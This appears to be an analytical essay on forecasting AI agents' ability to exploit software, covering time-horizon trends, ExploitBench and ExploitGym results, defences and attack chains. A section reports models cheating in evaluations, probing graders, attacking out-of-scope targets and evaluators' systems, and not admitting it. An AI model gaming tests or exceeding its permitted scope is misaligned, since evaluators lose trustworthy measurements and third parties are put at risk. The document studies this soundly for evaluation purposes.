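An agent's average risk of failure per hour can be lower on longer tasks even if the risk stays constant during each task, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each hour on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 94.5% on one-hour tasks and 47% on 20-hour tasks. Extending the one-hour result at constant risk would predict only 32% at 20 hours, so a forecaster might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

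Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's type of curve could come entirely from such a mixture whenever β is 1 or less. The same curve also fits a risk that rises or falls within each task, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show which explanation is correct.

Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. In the example, two runs of the same 20-hour task would both succeed 34% of the time, but only 22% of the time if every task were equally risky. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on one of METR's tasks had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular tasks that a model can't do, rather than from random slips that could happen on any task.

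This matters for attackers because retrying corrects slips but does not help when the model lacks the necessary ability. It also means an average 99% horizon can be misleading. In the example, the average horizon is about 10 minutes, but the horizon is an hour on the less risky tasks and 6 minutes on the others. An attacker who could recognise the easier targets would be far more reliable than the average suggests.

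Ord's calculation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 72% when the same steps began a chain of 48. A second model lost even more accuracy. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the first model's loss and about half of the second's. Results from small models doing arithmetic are only weak evidence about hacking, but if hacking tasks show the same effect, agents would be more reliable on short tasks than their failures on long ones suggest, and the 99% horizon would be longer than 38 minutes.

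### Sudden jumps in success

Under Ord's model, each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate on a given task with its square root. An agent that starts at 5% would rise to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83%, 91% and then 95%. Those six doublings would take 28 months at AISI's pace of one doubling every 4.7 months.

Some recent results fit this gradual pattern. The rise from 15% to 38% on FrontierCyber corresponds roughly to one doubling. Success rates on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, have also risen steadily. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%. The rise from 27% to 59% corresponds to about 1.3 doublings.

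Other results rose much faster. If "near zero" on Irregular's hard tier meant 2%, the rise to 60% was nearly three doublings in about five months, or one every seven weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were about one doubling apart on FrontierCyber, but on AISI's hardened Zero Energy range, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Astra's successor then succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

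A single missing skill could produce such a jump. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and an agent has a 98% chance of completing each step except one, where its chance is 1%. It completes the whole attack 0.6% of the time. If the next model learns the missing skill and has a 98% chance on that step too, the success rate rises to 55%, even though the model is no better at the other 29 steps. Ord's model cannot predict this because it spreads the risk evenly over the task.

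Counting only complete attacks can also make steady progress look sudden. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, but an earlier model's best run had already reached step 22. The average number of steps completed rose only from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview. An evaluator who recorded the steps would have had some warning.

For a particular kind of target, near-certain success could therefore come much sooner than a horizon trend predicts. It could also remain out of reach while average performance keeps improving. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of evading detection, against 51% for Sol, despite its large gains elsewhere. A horizon trend predicts average performance over many tasks better than it predicts whether agents will soon defeat one specific defence.

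### How horizon projections go wrong

A horizon becomes hard to measure once a model solves almost every task. If an agent completes all the tasks in a suite, any horizon well above the longest task fits the results about equally well. AISI keeps its token budget low, at 2.5 million, partly because its best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

METR had the same problem with Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace on METR's tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks were also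 getting harder to measure.

New tests may not solve this for long. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". Astra averaged 100% on two of Irregular's three groups of Atomic challenges, network attacks and vulnerability research, so a better model could not score higher on either.

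Long tasks are also scarce. AISI's estimates of long horizons depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it had few human timings for those. If experts needed half as long as AISI assumed for every task, all its horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If AISI overestimated the times for only the long tasks, it would also have overestimated the rate of progress.

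In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested, so the 38-minute figure is extrapolated from a number that was itself extrapolated. The 2-hour horizon at the smaller budget is also puzzling, because Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt at that budget. Perhaps the 2-hour figure comes from a trend fitted to several models, and Mythos Preview was well above that trend.

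Raising the token budget partway through a series can look like progress. Someone who compared Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes at 2.5 million tokens with the frontier's 14 hours at 50 million would count 5.7 doublings. Nearly half of them would come from the larger budget, since the frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens was about 2 hours.

A trend fitted to a handful of models can go out of date with the next release. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon METR measured on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she went higher to allow for a recent acceleration. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in March she judged that her forecasts were already much too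 conservative.

Even release dates can mislead, because a developer can improve a model without renaming it. The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones more often than the earlier one and completed Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A chart with one point per named model would have missed that improvement or assigned it to the wrong month.

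## Finding the tasks that more effort may never solve

A time-horizon projection assumes that agents will eventually solve every task, but any impossible task in a test keeps the score below 100%. A forecaster therefore has to find out why agents fail the remaining tasks before judging whether the score can reach 100%.

An agent can fail for four different reasons. Suppose its task is to get a stranger's receipt from the museum's website:

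- It runs out of tokens before it tries the right page. A larger budget would fix this.
- It lacks a necessary ability, such as working out how the site numbers its receipts. More tokens may not help, but a better model might succeed.
- The flaw gives no route to the receipt, perhaps because the missing check affects only a page of opening hours. No agent will ever succeed with that flaw.
- The test is broken. The evaluator's copy of the site may contain no receipts, or the grader may reject a correct answer.

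A success rate counts all four as the same failure. Better agents cannot overcome a flaw that is useless to attackers or a test that is broken, but of these two, only the useless flaw limits real attackers as well as the score.

### Where agents stop on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* gives unusually detailed evidence about failures because it records how far an agent got. For each of 41 V8 flaws, Lee and Brumley gave the agent the source code, a short description and the patch, but no existing exploit. They left the usual defences of a V8 release on. Each run lasted up to 300 turns, with one round of reasoning and one action per turn.

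The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages:

1. Reaching the code that the patch changed (two capabilities).
2. Triggering the flaw, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the patched one (three).
3. Gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's objects (four).
4. Gaining control over memory outside that sandbox (five).
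5. Taking over the program, ending in arbitrary code execution (two).

This sandbox is part of V8, and the browser has a second sandbox around it. An attacker who completes all five stages therefore controls roughly one browser tab, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

The table shows the results in May 2026, when every model used the same plain harness. It counts the flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only arbitrary code execution.

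| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
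| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four weakest models rarely got further than triggering a flaw. The next four often gained some control inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it. By Lee and Brumley's counts, Mythos Preview escaped on only 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained control inside, and went on to run code on 18 of those 21. The sandbox was its biggest obstacle too, although Lee and Brumley describe the model as having no such barrier.

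Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked ability rather than turns, because the models' failed runs ended at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. This is reasonable evidence, although agents also give up early on tasks they could finish. Lee and Brumley's second argument, that each new capability took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, is weaker because Mythos Preview's successful runs first gained control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns and achieved code execution between turns 110 and 200.

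### What predicted success

The public models got furthest on flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another while running WebAssembly, a compact language that browsers run alongside JavaScript. They gained no control from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript as it runs. Lee and Brumley suggest that the WebAssembly flaws involve a small, self-contained part of the code, whereas exploiting the compiler flaws requires an agent to reason about several stages of optimisation and their timing.

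A type of flaw can be exploitable even if eight models fail to exploit it. A forecaster in May might have concluded that the compiler flaws were unexploitable, but Mythos Preview's 18 successes included three flaws in the compiler and related parts of V8, along with six in WebAssembly. The other nine came from an older group that Lee and Brumley did not sort by type, so the evidence that type stops mattering for strong models is thin.

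Switching to OpenAI's Codex harness helped GPT-5.5 but did not close the gap. The model gained control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws instead of 13 and achieved code execution on one. The average cost per run fell from $51 to $10.

Lee and Brumley also tested coaching, in which the harness told agents to submit their work, wrap up near the end, or continue if they had stopped early. This raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox from 13 to 22 but halved Gemini's from 16 to 8, partly because connection failures ended more of its runs. With coaching, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21, but achieved code execution on 16 instead of 18. The extra escapes suggest that a lack of persistence was part of its problem, but the small drop in code execution could easily be chance.

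Mythos Preview was also expensive, at about $204 per run without coaching. Including failed runs, each flaw it exploited cost about $1,400, while Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw. The results are not fully independent of Anthropic, which developed the model. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify.

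### Scores since May

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed *ExploitBench* scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. A model that doesn't achieve code execution on a flaw still gets a sixteenth of full credit for each capability it shows, so the scores are not the shares of flaws that the models exploited. A model that completed the first four stages on every flaw but never achieved code execution would score 87.5%.

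Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 achieved code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%), half of them with coaching. Each flaw had ten runs, so the model exploited at least 23 of the 41 flaws.

Astra, a newer model, achieved a perfect score within four months, which suggests that most of the May failures came from a lack of ability. But the score does not prove that all 41 flaws are exploitable, because in at least one run Astra exploited a different flaw from the one assigned.

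Results were very different on OpenAI's newer set of 20 V8 flaws, where Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra may have memorized some of the older flaws, and the newer test is also stricter, because agents must use the specified flaw and make the exploit work in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution under the test's conditions, in which case no agent could score 100%.

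Some of the failures were clearly due to budget. OpenAI says that the 300-turn limit held Sol's score down, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's failures are harder to interpret. Its 39% score on 20 flaws works out to 7.8 successes, so it must be an average over several runs. Astra could have exploited about eight flaws every time and the rest never, or all 20 some of the time. The number of successes on each flaw would show which is closer to the truth.

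### Expert review and newer models

The most direct way to estimate a ceiling is to have experts examine the failures and judge which tasks anyone could solve. *ExploitGym* reached its estimate of 60–70% this way. But experts can underestimate what agents can do. The publicly known exploits for one *ExploitBench* flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed a more reliable approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out.

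Astra failed to exploit this same flaw in the run where it used a different one. If Astra had been the only model tested, an evaluator might have listed exploiting this flaw as an impossible task. An expert's judgement that a task is impossible is more convincing when it rests on a specific obstacle, such as corrupted memory that the program never uses, than when the exploit merely looks too difficult.

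Newer models provide another check, because any task they solve was possible even if older models failed it. SRE-Bench has 262 tasks in which agents work out what a program does without its source code. The programs are private, so agents are unlikely to have seen them in training. Within four attempts, Sol solved 180 tasks (69%) and Astra solved 260, so at least 80 of the 82 tasks Sol failed were possible. Sol's score would therefore have been too low an estimate of the highest achievable score.

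Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested models on crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 runs, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87% of runs, so when it failed, it was usually near the end. More generally, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them.

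Sometimes better models make no difference. Anthropic also asked the three models to find flaws in up-to-date open-source programs. Opus 5 succeeded in 79.4% of runs, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. Perhaps about a fifth of the programs have no flaw that the test can detect. An evaluator could check whether the models fail on the same programs. If their failures were unrelated, any two models would both fail on only about 4% of programs. Much more overlap would suggest a common obstacle, though that obstacle could be a skill that all three models lack.

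### Estimating the ceiling from repeated runs

The overlap between successes can also give a numerical estimate of the ceiling. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws without coaching and 16 with it. Cheng and colleagues report that it exploited 21 in total, so it must have exploited 13 both with and without coaching. The coached runs thus exploited 13 of the 18 flaws from the uncoached runs, or 72%. If they also exploited 72% of all the exploitable flaws, there would be about 22 exploitable flaws, and the ceiling would be 54%.

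Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals. It assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch, but flaws are not equally easy to exploit. The same easy flaws appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Astra later got credit for 41 flaws, not 22. Comparing models from different developers would reduce this bias if the models had different strengths, but wouldn't remove it.

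A more flexible method fits a statistical model in which some share of the tasks is unsolvable and the rest have varying chances of success per run. Mythos Preview's uncoached results show how much the answer depends on those chances. It exploited 18 flaws in three runs each, and the median exploited flaw fell in two of the three. At least three versions of the model fit both facts:

| Assumed chance of success on solvable flaws | Solvable flaws | Unsolvable share |
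|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds on every flaw | 19 | 54% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 100% | 24 | 41% |
| Mostly low, with half of the flaws below 14% | 41 | 0% |

In the first version, all three runs would fail on an exploitable flaw only 4% of the time, so almost all the flaws that no run exploited must be impossible to exploit. In the last version, all three runs would often fail on a typical flaw, so the failures could occur even if every flaw were exploitable.

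The full distribution of results would help to choose between these versions. If every solvable flaw had a two-thirds chance of being exploited in each run, 23% of the exploited flaws would have been exploited in just one of the three runs, compared with 45% if most chances were low. A large number of tasks solved only once would suggest that many others were solvable but missed by chance. But even a perfect estimate would apply only to Mythos Preview in that harness, because the method cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that this model cannot do.

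### What happens when 5% of the tasks are broken

Evaluators regularly find broken items in their tests. SEC-Bench Pro tests agents on 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and its public grader is supposed to check whether an agent triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the grader could not trace the cause accurately enough, which created an "error ceiling", so it added a separate agent to investigate. OpenAI also stopped using a test of AI research skills, partly because some problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. *ExploitGym* has shrunk from 898 tasks to 869. If the missing 29 were broken, the highest possible score on the original set was about 97%.

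Suppose that 5% of the tasks in a suite are broken in a way that makes success impossible, and that each tenfold increase in tokens halves an agent's failures on the other 95%:

| Tokens, relative to the start | Success on working tasks | Recorded success | Share of recorded failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57.0% | – |
| 10 | 80% | 76.0% | 44% |
| 100 | 90% | 85.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90.3% | 33% |
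| 10,000 | 97.5% | 92.6% | 24% |

Broken tasks in the test cap the agent's score at 95%. Because these tasks always count as failures, each increase in effort removes a smaller share of the recorded failures, even though the agent improves at a constant rate. That pattern normally suggests a ceiling, so a forecaster who missed the broken tasks would wrongly conclude that agents were running out of exploitable flaws.

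Broken tasks distort measured success rates most when an agent is close to solving every working task. An agent that solves 99% of working tasks would score about 94%, so its failure rate would look six times as high as it is. Broken tasks would also make it practically impossible to support a claim of 99% success with 299 successes in a row on different tasks, because a random sample of 299 would avoid every broken task only about once in five million tries.

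Broken tasks are easiest to find when agents solve most tasks, because few failures are left to inspect. At a recorded score of 94% on 500 tasks, experts would need to examine only 30 failures. But they should also inspect some of the successes, since correcting only the failures can bias the score upward.

### Successes that are not exploits

An agent can also record a success without exploiting anything. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports attempted cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or its designers did not intend. In the cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

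The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with cheating attempts ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often.

An attempt to cheat does not necessarily produce a false success. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. CAISI, its American counterpart, did find successful cheating when it searched its older transcripts. It reports that some models had found walkthroughs and answers to hacking puzzles online.

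Counting cheating as success could inflate a score enough to undermine a claim of near-certain success. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 60 of its 475 runs. If a grader had counted all 60 as successes and none were legitimate, the score would have been 12.6 percentage points too high. An error that large could make a true success rate of about 86% look like 99%.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often omitted the cheating. AISI therefore has another language model read the full record of each run and flag suspicious actions, and combines this with manual review. AISI tested this monitor on cases that people had already identified, but warns that the monitor may still miss some cheating, so the published rates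 are minimums.

A well-designed grader can stop many shortcuts from earning credit. Lee and Brumley test each submission on a clean copy of V8 that the agent cannot alter. They repeat the test three times with different random secrets and memory layouts, and give credit only if the exploit works every time. When they audited 615 runs, they found 429 submissions with a hardcoded memory address, none of which earned credit. They also found 19 cases of agents trying to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, all of which failed. However, a grader this strict may reject an exploit that works most of the time.

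Other graders check which flaw the agent used. On *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview captured the secret that proves code execution in 226 tasks, but used the intended flaw in only 157. A language model judges which flaw was used. In Anthropic's later tests, the model that wrote the exploit also judged it, so any weakness in the model could affect both the attempt and the verdict.

Cheating can be especially misleading on impossible tasks, where an agent has no legitimate way to succeed. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. OpenAI later built tests from the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks, some of them impossible, and added tempting targets outside the permitted scope. Sol went after those targets in about half of the tests (OpenAI has published both 48%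 and 56%), while Astra never did.

If 5% of the tasks in a suite are impossible and an agent successfully cheats on all of them, its score can reach 100% and hide the true ceiling of 95%. Evaluators can guard against this by adding tasks they know to be impossible. Any success on those is false, and an agent that "solves" three out of ten has probably obtained some of its other successes in the same way.

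## Allowing for hardened and changing targets

An agent that exploits a software flaw in a test may still fail against the same program on a customer's computer, which runs defences that testers often switch off. The customer's program also changes, sometimes every week. A forecaster has to allow for both differences before applying a test score to real software.

### What the main defences do

Some defences remove a class of flaw, while others leave the flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. An AI can use extra compute to overcome that difficulty, but not to exploit a flaw that no longer exists.

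| Defence | Effect on memory flaws | What may still work for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised memory layout | Raises the cost of using them | A second flaw that reveals the layout |
| Sandbox | Limits what they give access to | A flaw in the sandbox or operating system |
| Memory tagging | Raises the cost of using them | A lucky match, or knowledge of the tags |
| Memory-safe language | Removes them from ordinary code | Sections without checks, and errors of logic |
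| Formal verification | Removes those that the proof covers | Anything outside the proof's assumptions |

Randomising the memory layout puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places each time it starts, so an attacker who has corrupted some memory doesn't know where to find anything useful. If there are a million equally likely layouts, a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. But a second flaw that reveals an address can make guessing unnecessary, so in practice the attacker often needs two flaws instead of one.

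A sandbox limits what an attacker gains by taking over part of a program, so someone who controls a browser tab may still need another flaw to reach the user's files.

With memory tagging, the processor gives each block of memory a small tag and checks that the program's reference to the block carries the same tag. If the tags differ, the program stops. Arm processors have 16 possible tags, so a stray access to a block with a random tag has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. An exploit that needed three lucky matches would work about once in 4,096 attempts.

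Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent ordinary code from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. With some exceptions, this removes the flaws that most exploit benchmarks consist of. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks in marked sections. Rewriting V8 in Rust would not remove all its memory flaws either, because V8's compiler produces new machine code while a web page runs, and a mistake in the compiler's logic can make that code unsafe. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent missing permission checks, so the museum could write its whole website in Rust and still fail to check that the person requesting a receipt is the one who paid.

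### What a proof covers

Formal verification offers the strongest guarantee because it can cover every input, while testing covers only some. A programmer states a property, such as never reading outside the program's own memory, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has it.

Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. AI has greatly reduced the work proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

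According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude converted the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the tested code fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 per machine instruction. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

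These proofs apply to copies of the libraries compiled for RISC-V processors, which few laptops or phones use, and only to the uses that the fuzzing tests covered. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a verification company, but an incident supports their point. A formally verified cryptographic library gave users wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its low-level layers, and the security firm Symbolic Software (2026) criticised its makers. Bhargavan (2026), writing for a maker of such libraries, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should be precise about what they have verified and what they assume.

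Proofs of memory safety also don't cover logic errors, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. The museum's missing check is a logic error, and a proof could rule it out only if someone first wrote down the rule that a receipt belongs to its buyer.

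### ExploitGym with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* is the broadest measurement of how well standard defences work against AI agents, covering 898 flaws in three kinds of software. An agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. In the main test, the researchers turned the defences off and gave each agent one attempt per task.

They then turned on defences and reran each agent on the tasks it had solved. All three kinds of software had randomised memory layouts. Application programs also had stack canaries, which are secret values that let a program detect when something has overwritten nearby data. V8 had its sandbox, and the kernel restricted a feature that exposes more of its code to ordinary users.

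| Software | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With defences on, Mythos Preview solved 29% of the tasks it had solved with them off, and GPT-5.5 solved 18%. GPT-5.4 fell from 54 tasks to 3, and the four weakest models fell from a combined 38 to none. Stronger models therefore lost a smaller share of their successes. Mythos Preview still solved nearly as many tasks with defences on as GPT-5.4 had with them off, which suggests that these defences delay agents' progress more than they stop it.

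The design of the rerun could mislead in two ways. First, some of the successes may have been lost to chance rather than to the defences. If Mythos Preview had a 70% chance of repeating each success under the original conditions, a rerun with defences still off would have produced about 110 successes, and the 45 successes with defences on should be compared with that number rather than with 157. Second, the researchers did not retry tasks that an agent had failed the first time, and it might have solved some of them with defences on. Running every task several times in both conditions would remove both problems.

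Time also limited the scores. With two hours per task, the models together solved 190 different tasks. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 six hours per task, the total rose to 239. Opus 4.6 had stopped improving within 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits at the end. If 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable, as the benchmark's creators think, 239 is about 40% of the possible total. Defences were off in these longer runs.

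An agent that can't exploit one flaw may use another. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it did not use the assigned flaw, usually because it had come across a more useful one nearby. In a few cases, agents decided the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for a different one. Proving that one flaw is unexploitable therefore doesn't show that the program is safe.

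Other tests on the Linux kernel have produced much higher success rates, though on different sets of flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reported that, in an April assessment, Mythos Preview picked 40 potentially exploitable flaws out of 100 and wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and written 948 exploits that gained extra privileges. The success rate is 55% if each exploit used a different flaw. The closest figure from May is GPT-5.5's 11% on *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks, which also start from a flaw that the agent can trigger. Some of the difference could come from easier flaws, longer runs or weaker defences.

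Real systems don't always run the defences their makers intended. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude's findings in 25 projects included protections that were silently off. The score with defences off would be the better guide for attacks on such a system.

### The effect of chained stages

An attack on a hardened target usually has several stages, and the attacker has to complete all of them. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of success at each stage. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at each of five stages completes the attack only 77% of the time. At 99% per stage, it completes the attack 95% of the time, and to reach 99% overall it needs about 99.8% at every stage.

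One difficult stage can limit the overall success rate. If an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of four stages and a 50% chance of passing the fifth, it completes the attack 48% of the time, and perfecting the other four would add only two percentage points. On *ExploitBench*, the difficult stage for most models was V8's sandbox.

These calculations assume one try per stage. If an agent can save its progress and try each 95% stage twice, its chance at each stage rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all five rises from 77% to 98.8%. If a failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs three attempts at the whole attack to reach about the same chance. An attacker with a practice copy of the target can easily retry in either way, so extra stages protect the target much less.

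The stages may also not be independent. Suppose an agent completes every stage on 95% of targets and always fails at the first stage on the rest. It succeeds at each stage at least 95% of the time, but it completes 95% of attacks rather than the 77% expected if the stages were independent. Retries would not help with the remaining 5%. To tell whether the stages are independent, an evaluator needs to record where each attempt stopped and repeat the attempts on the same targets.

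### Attacks that got through every layer

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains from an unreleased research model. The model found the flaws itself, and Anthropic reported them to the software makers before publishing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists the outcomes:

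| Target | Outcome | Condition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Code runs on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user visits a web page | 20 October |
| Safari | A website reads the user's data from other sites | The user visits a web page | 29 June |
| Android | Someone copies data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
| Windows | A server crashes | The server accepts a certain type of web connection | April |
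| Linux | An attacker runs commands with full control, without logging in | The server runs a particular network feature | 15 October |

The Chrome result is the strongest evidence that layers of defense can fail together. The model combined four flaws so that an ordinary web page could run code outside the sandbox of an unmodified browser. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude's exploits for Firefox worked only because the testers had removed the sandbox. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

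We can't calculate a success rate from the five chains without knowing how many attempts failed. The chains also differ a lot. The Windows one only crashes a server, and the Android one requires the attacker to have the phone in hand. The Hacker News notes that outsiders can confirm the patches but not how much of the work the model did alone. Anthropic says the chains needed little human involvement but doesn't list what people did at each step.

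Chrome still had many flaws, however. Anthropic said it had reported 62 Chrome flaws, all rated high or critical, that Google fixed by the October release. Thirteen were sandbox escapes.

### How fixes change the target

The Chrome chain stopped working on any computer that installed the October update. A chain needs all its flaws, so fixing any one of them breaks it. If each of four flaws has a 10% chance per month of being fixed, independently of the others, the chain has a 66% chance of still working after one month and a 28% chance after three. An attacker can replace a fixed flaw, but must find another that works at the same stage of the chain.

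Defenders now use AI models to fix flaws in large batches. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) notes that Firefox 150 shipped in April with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An attacker who found the same flaws a week later could have used them only against people who had not updated. Any success rate measured on version 149 would have been out of date for version 150.

The number of fixes doesn't equal the number of attacks prevented. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the flaws were sandbox escapes, which an attacker could use only after taking over the part of the browser that displays web pages. Fixing an escape is still especially useful to defenders, because attackers could combine the same escape with many different flaws that give them that initial control. Mozilla found that AI covers the code where escapes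 occur far more thoroughly than fuzzing does.

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them. Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to its models, had led to only 217 fixes out of thousands of reported flaws, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

A forecaster should give the software version and date with every success rate. To learn whether agents are gaining on defenders, an evaluator could test each new agent on the current release of the same product, using the product's normal settings. Success rates on a fixed set of old flaws can rise as agents become more skilled, even while current products are getting harder to break into.

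### The patch gap

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the change shows them where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the patches for known flaws and asked for exploits. Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Given 21 Windows kernel patches, it wrote eight exploits that gained extra privileges. The Decoder reports that the first Firefox exploit was ready within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before users could install the fixed version.

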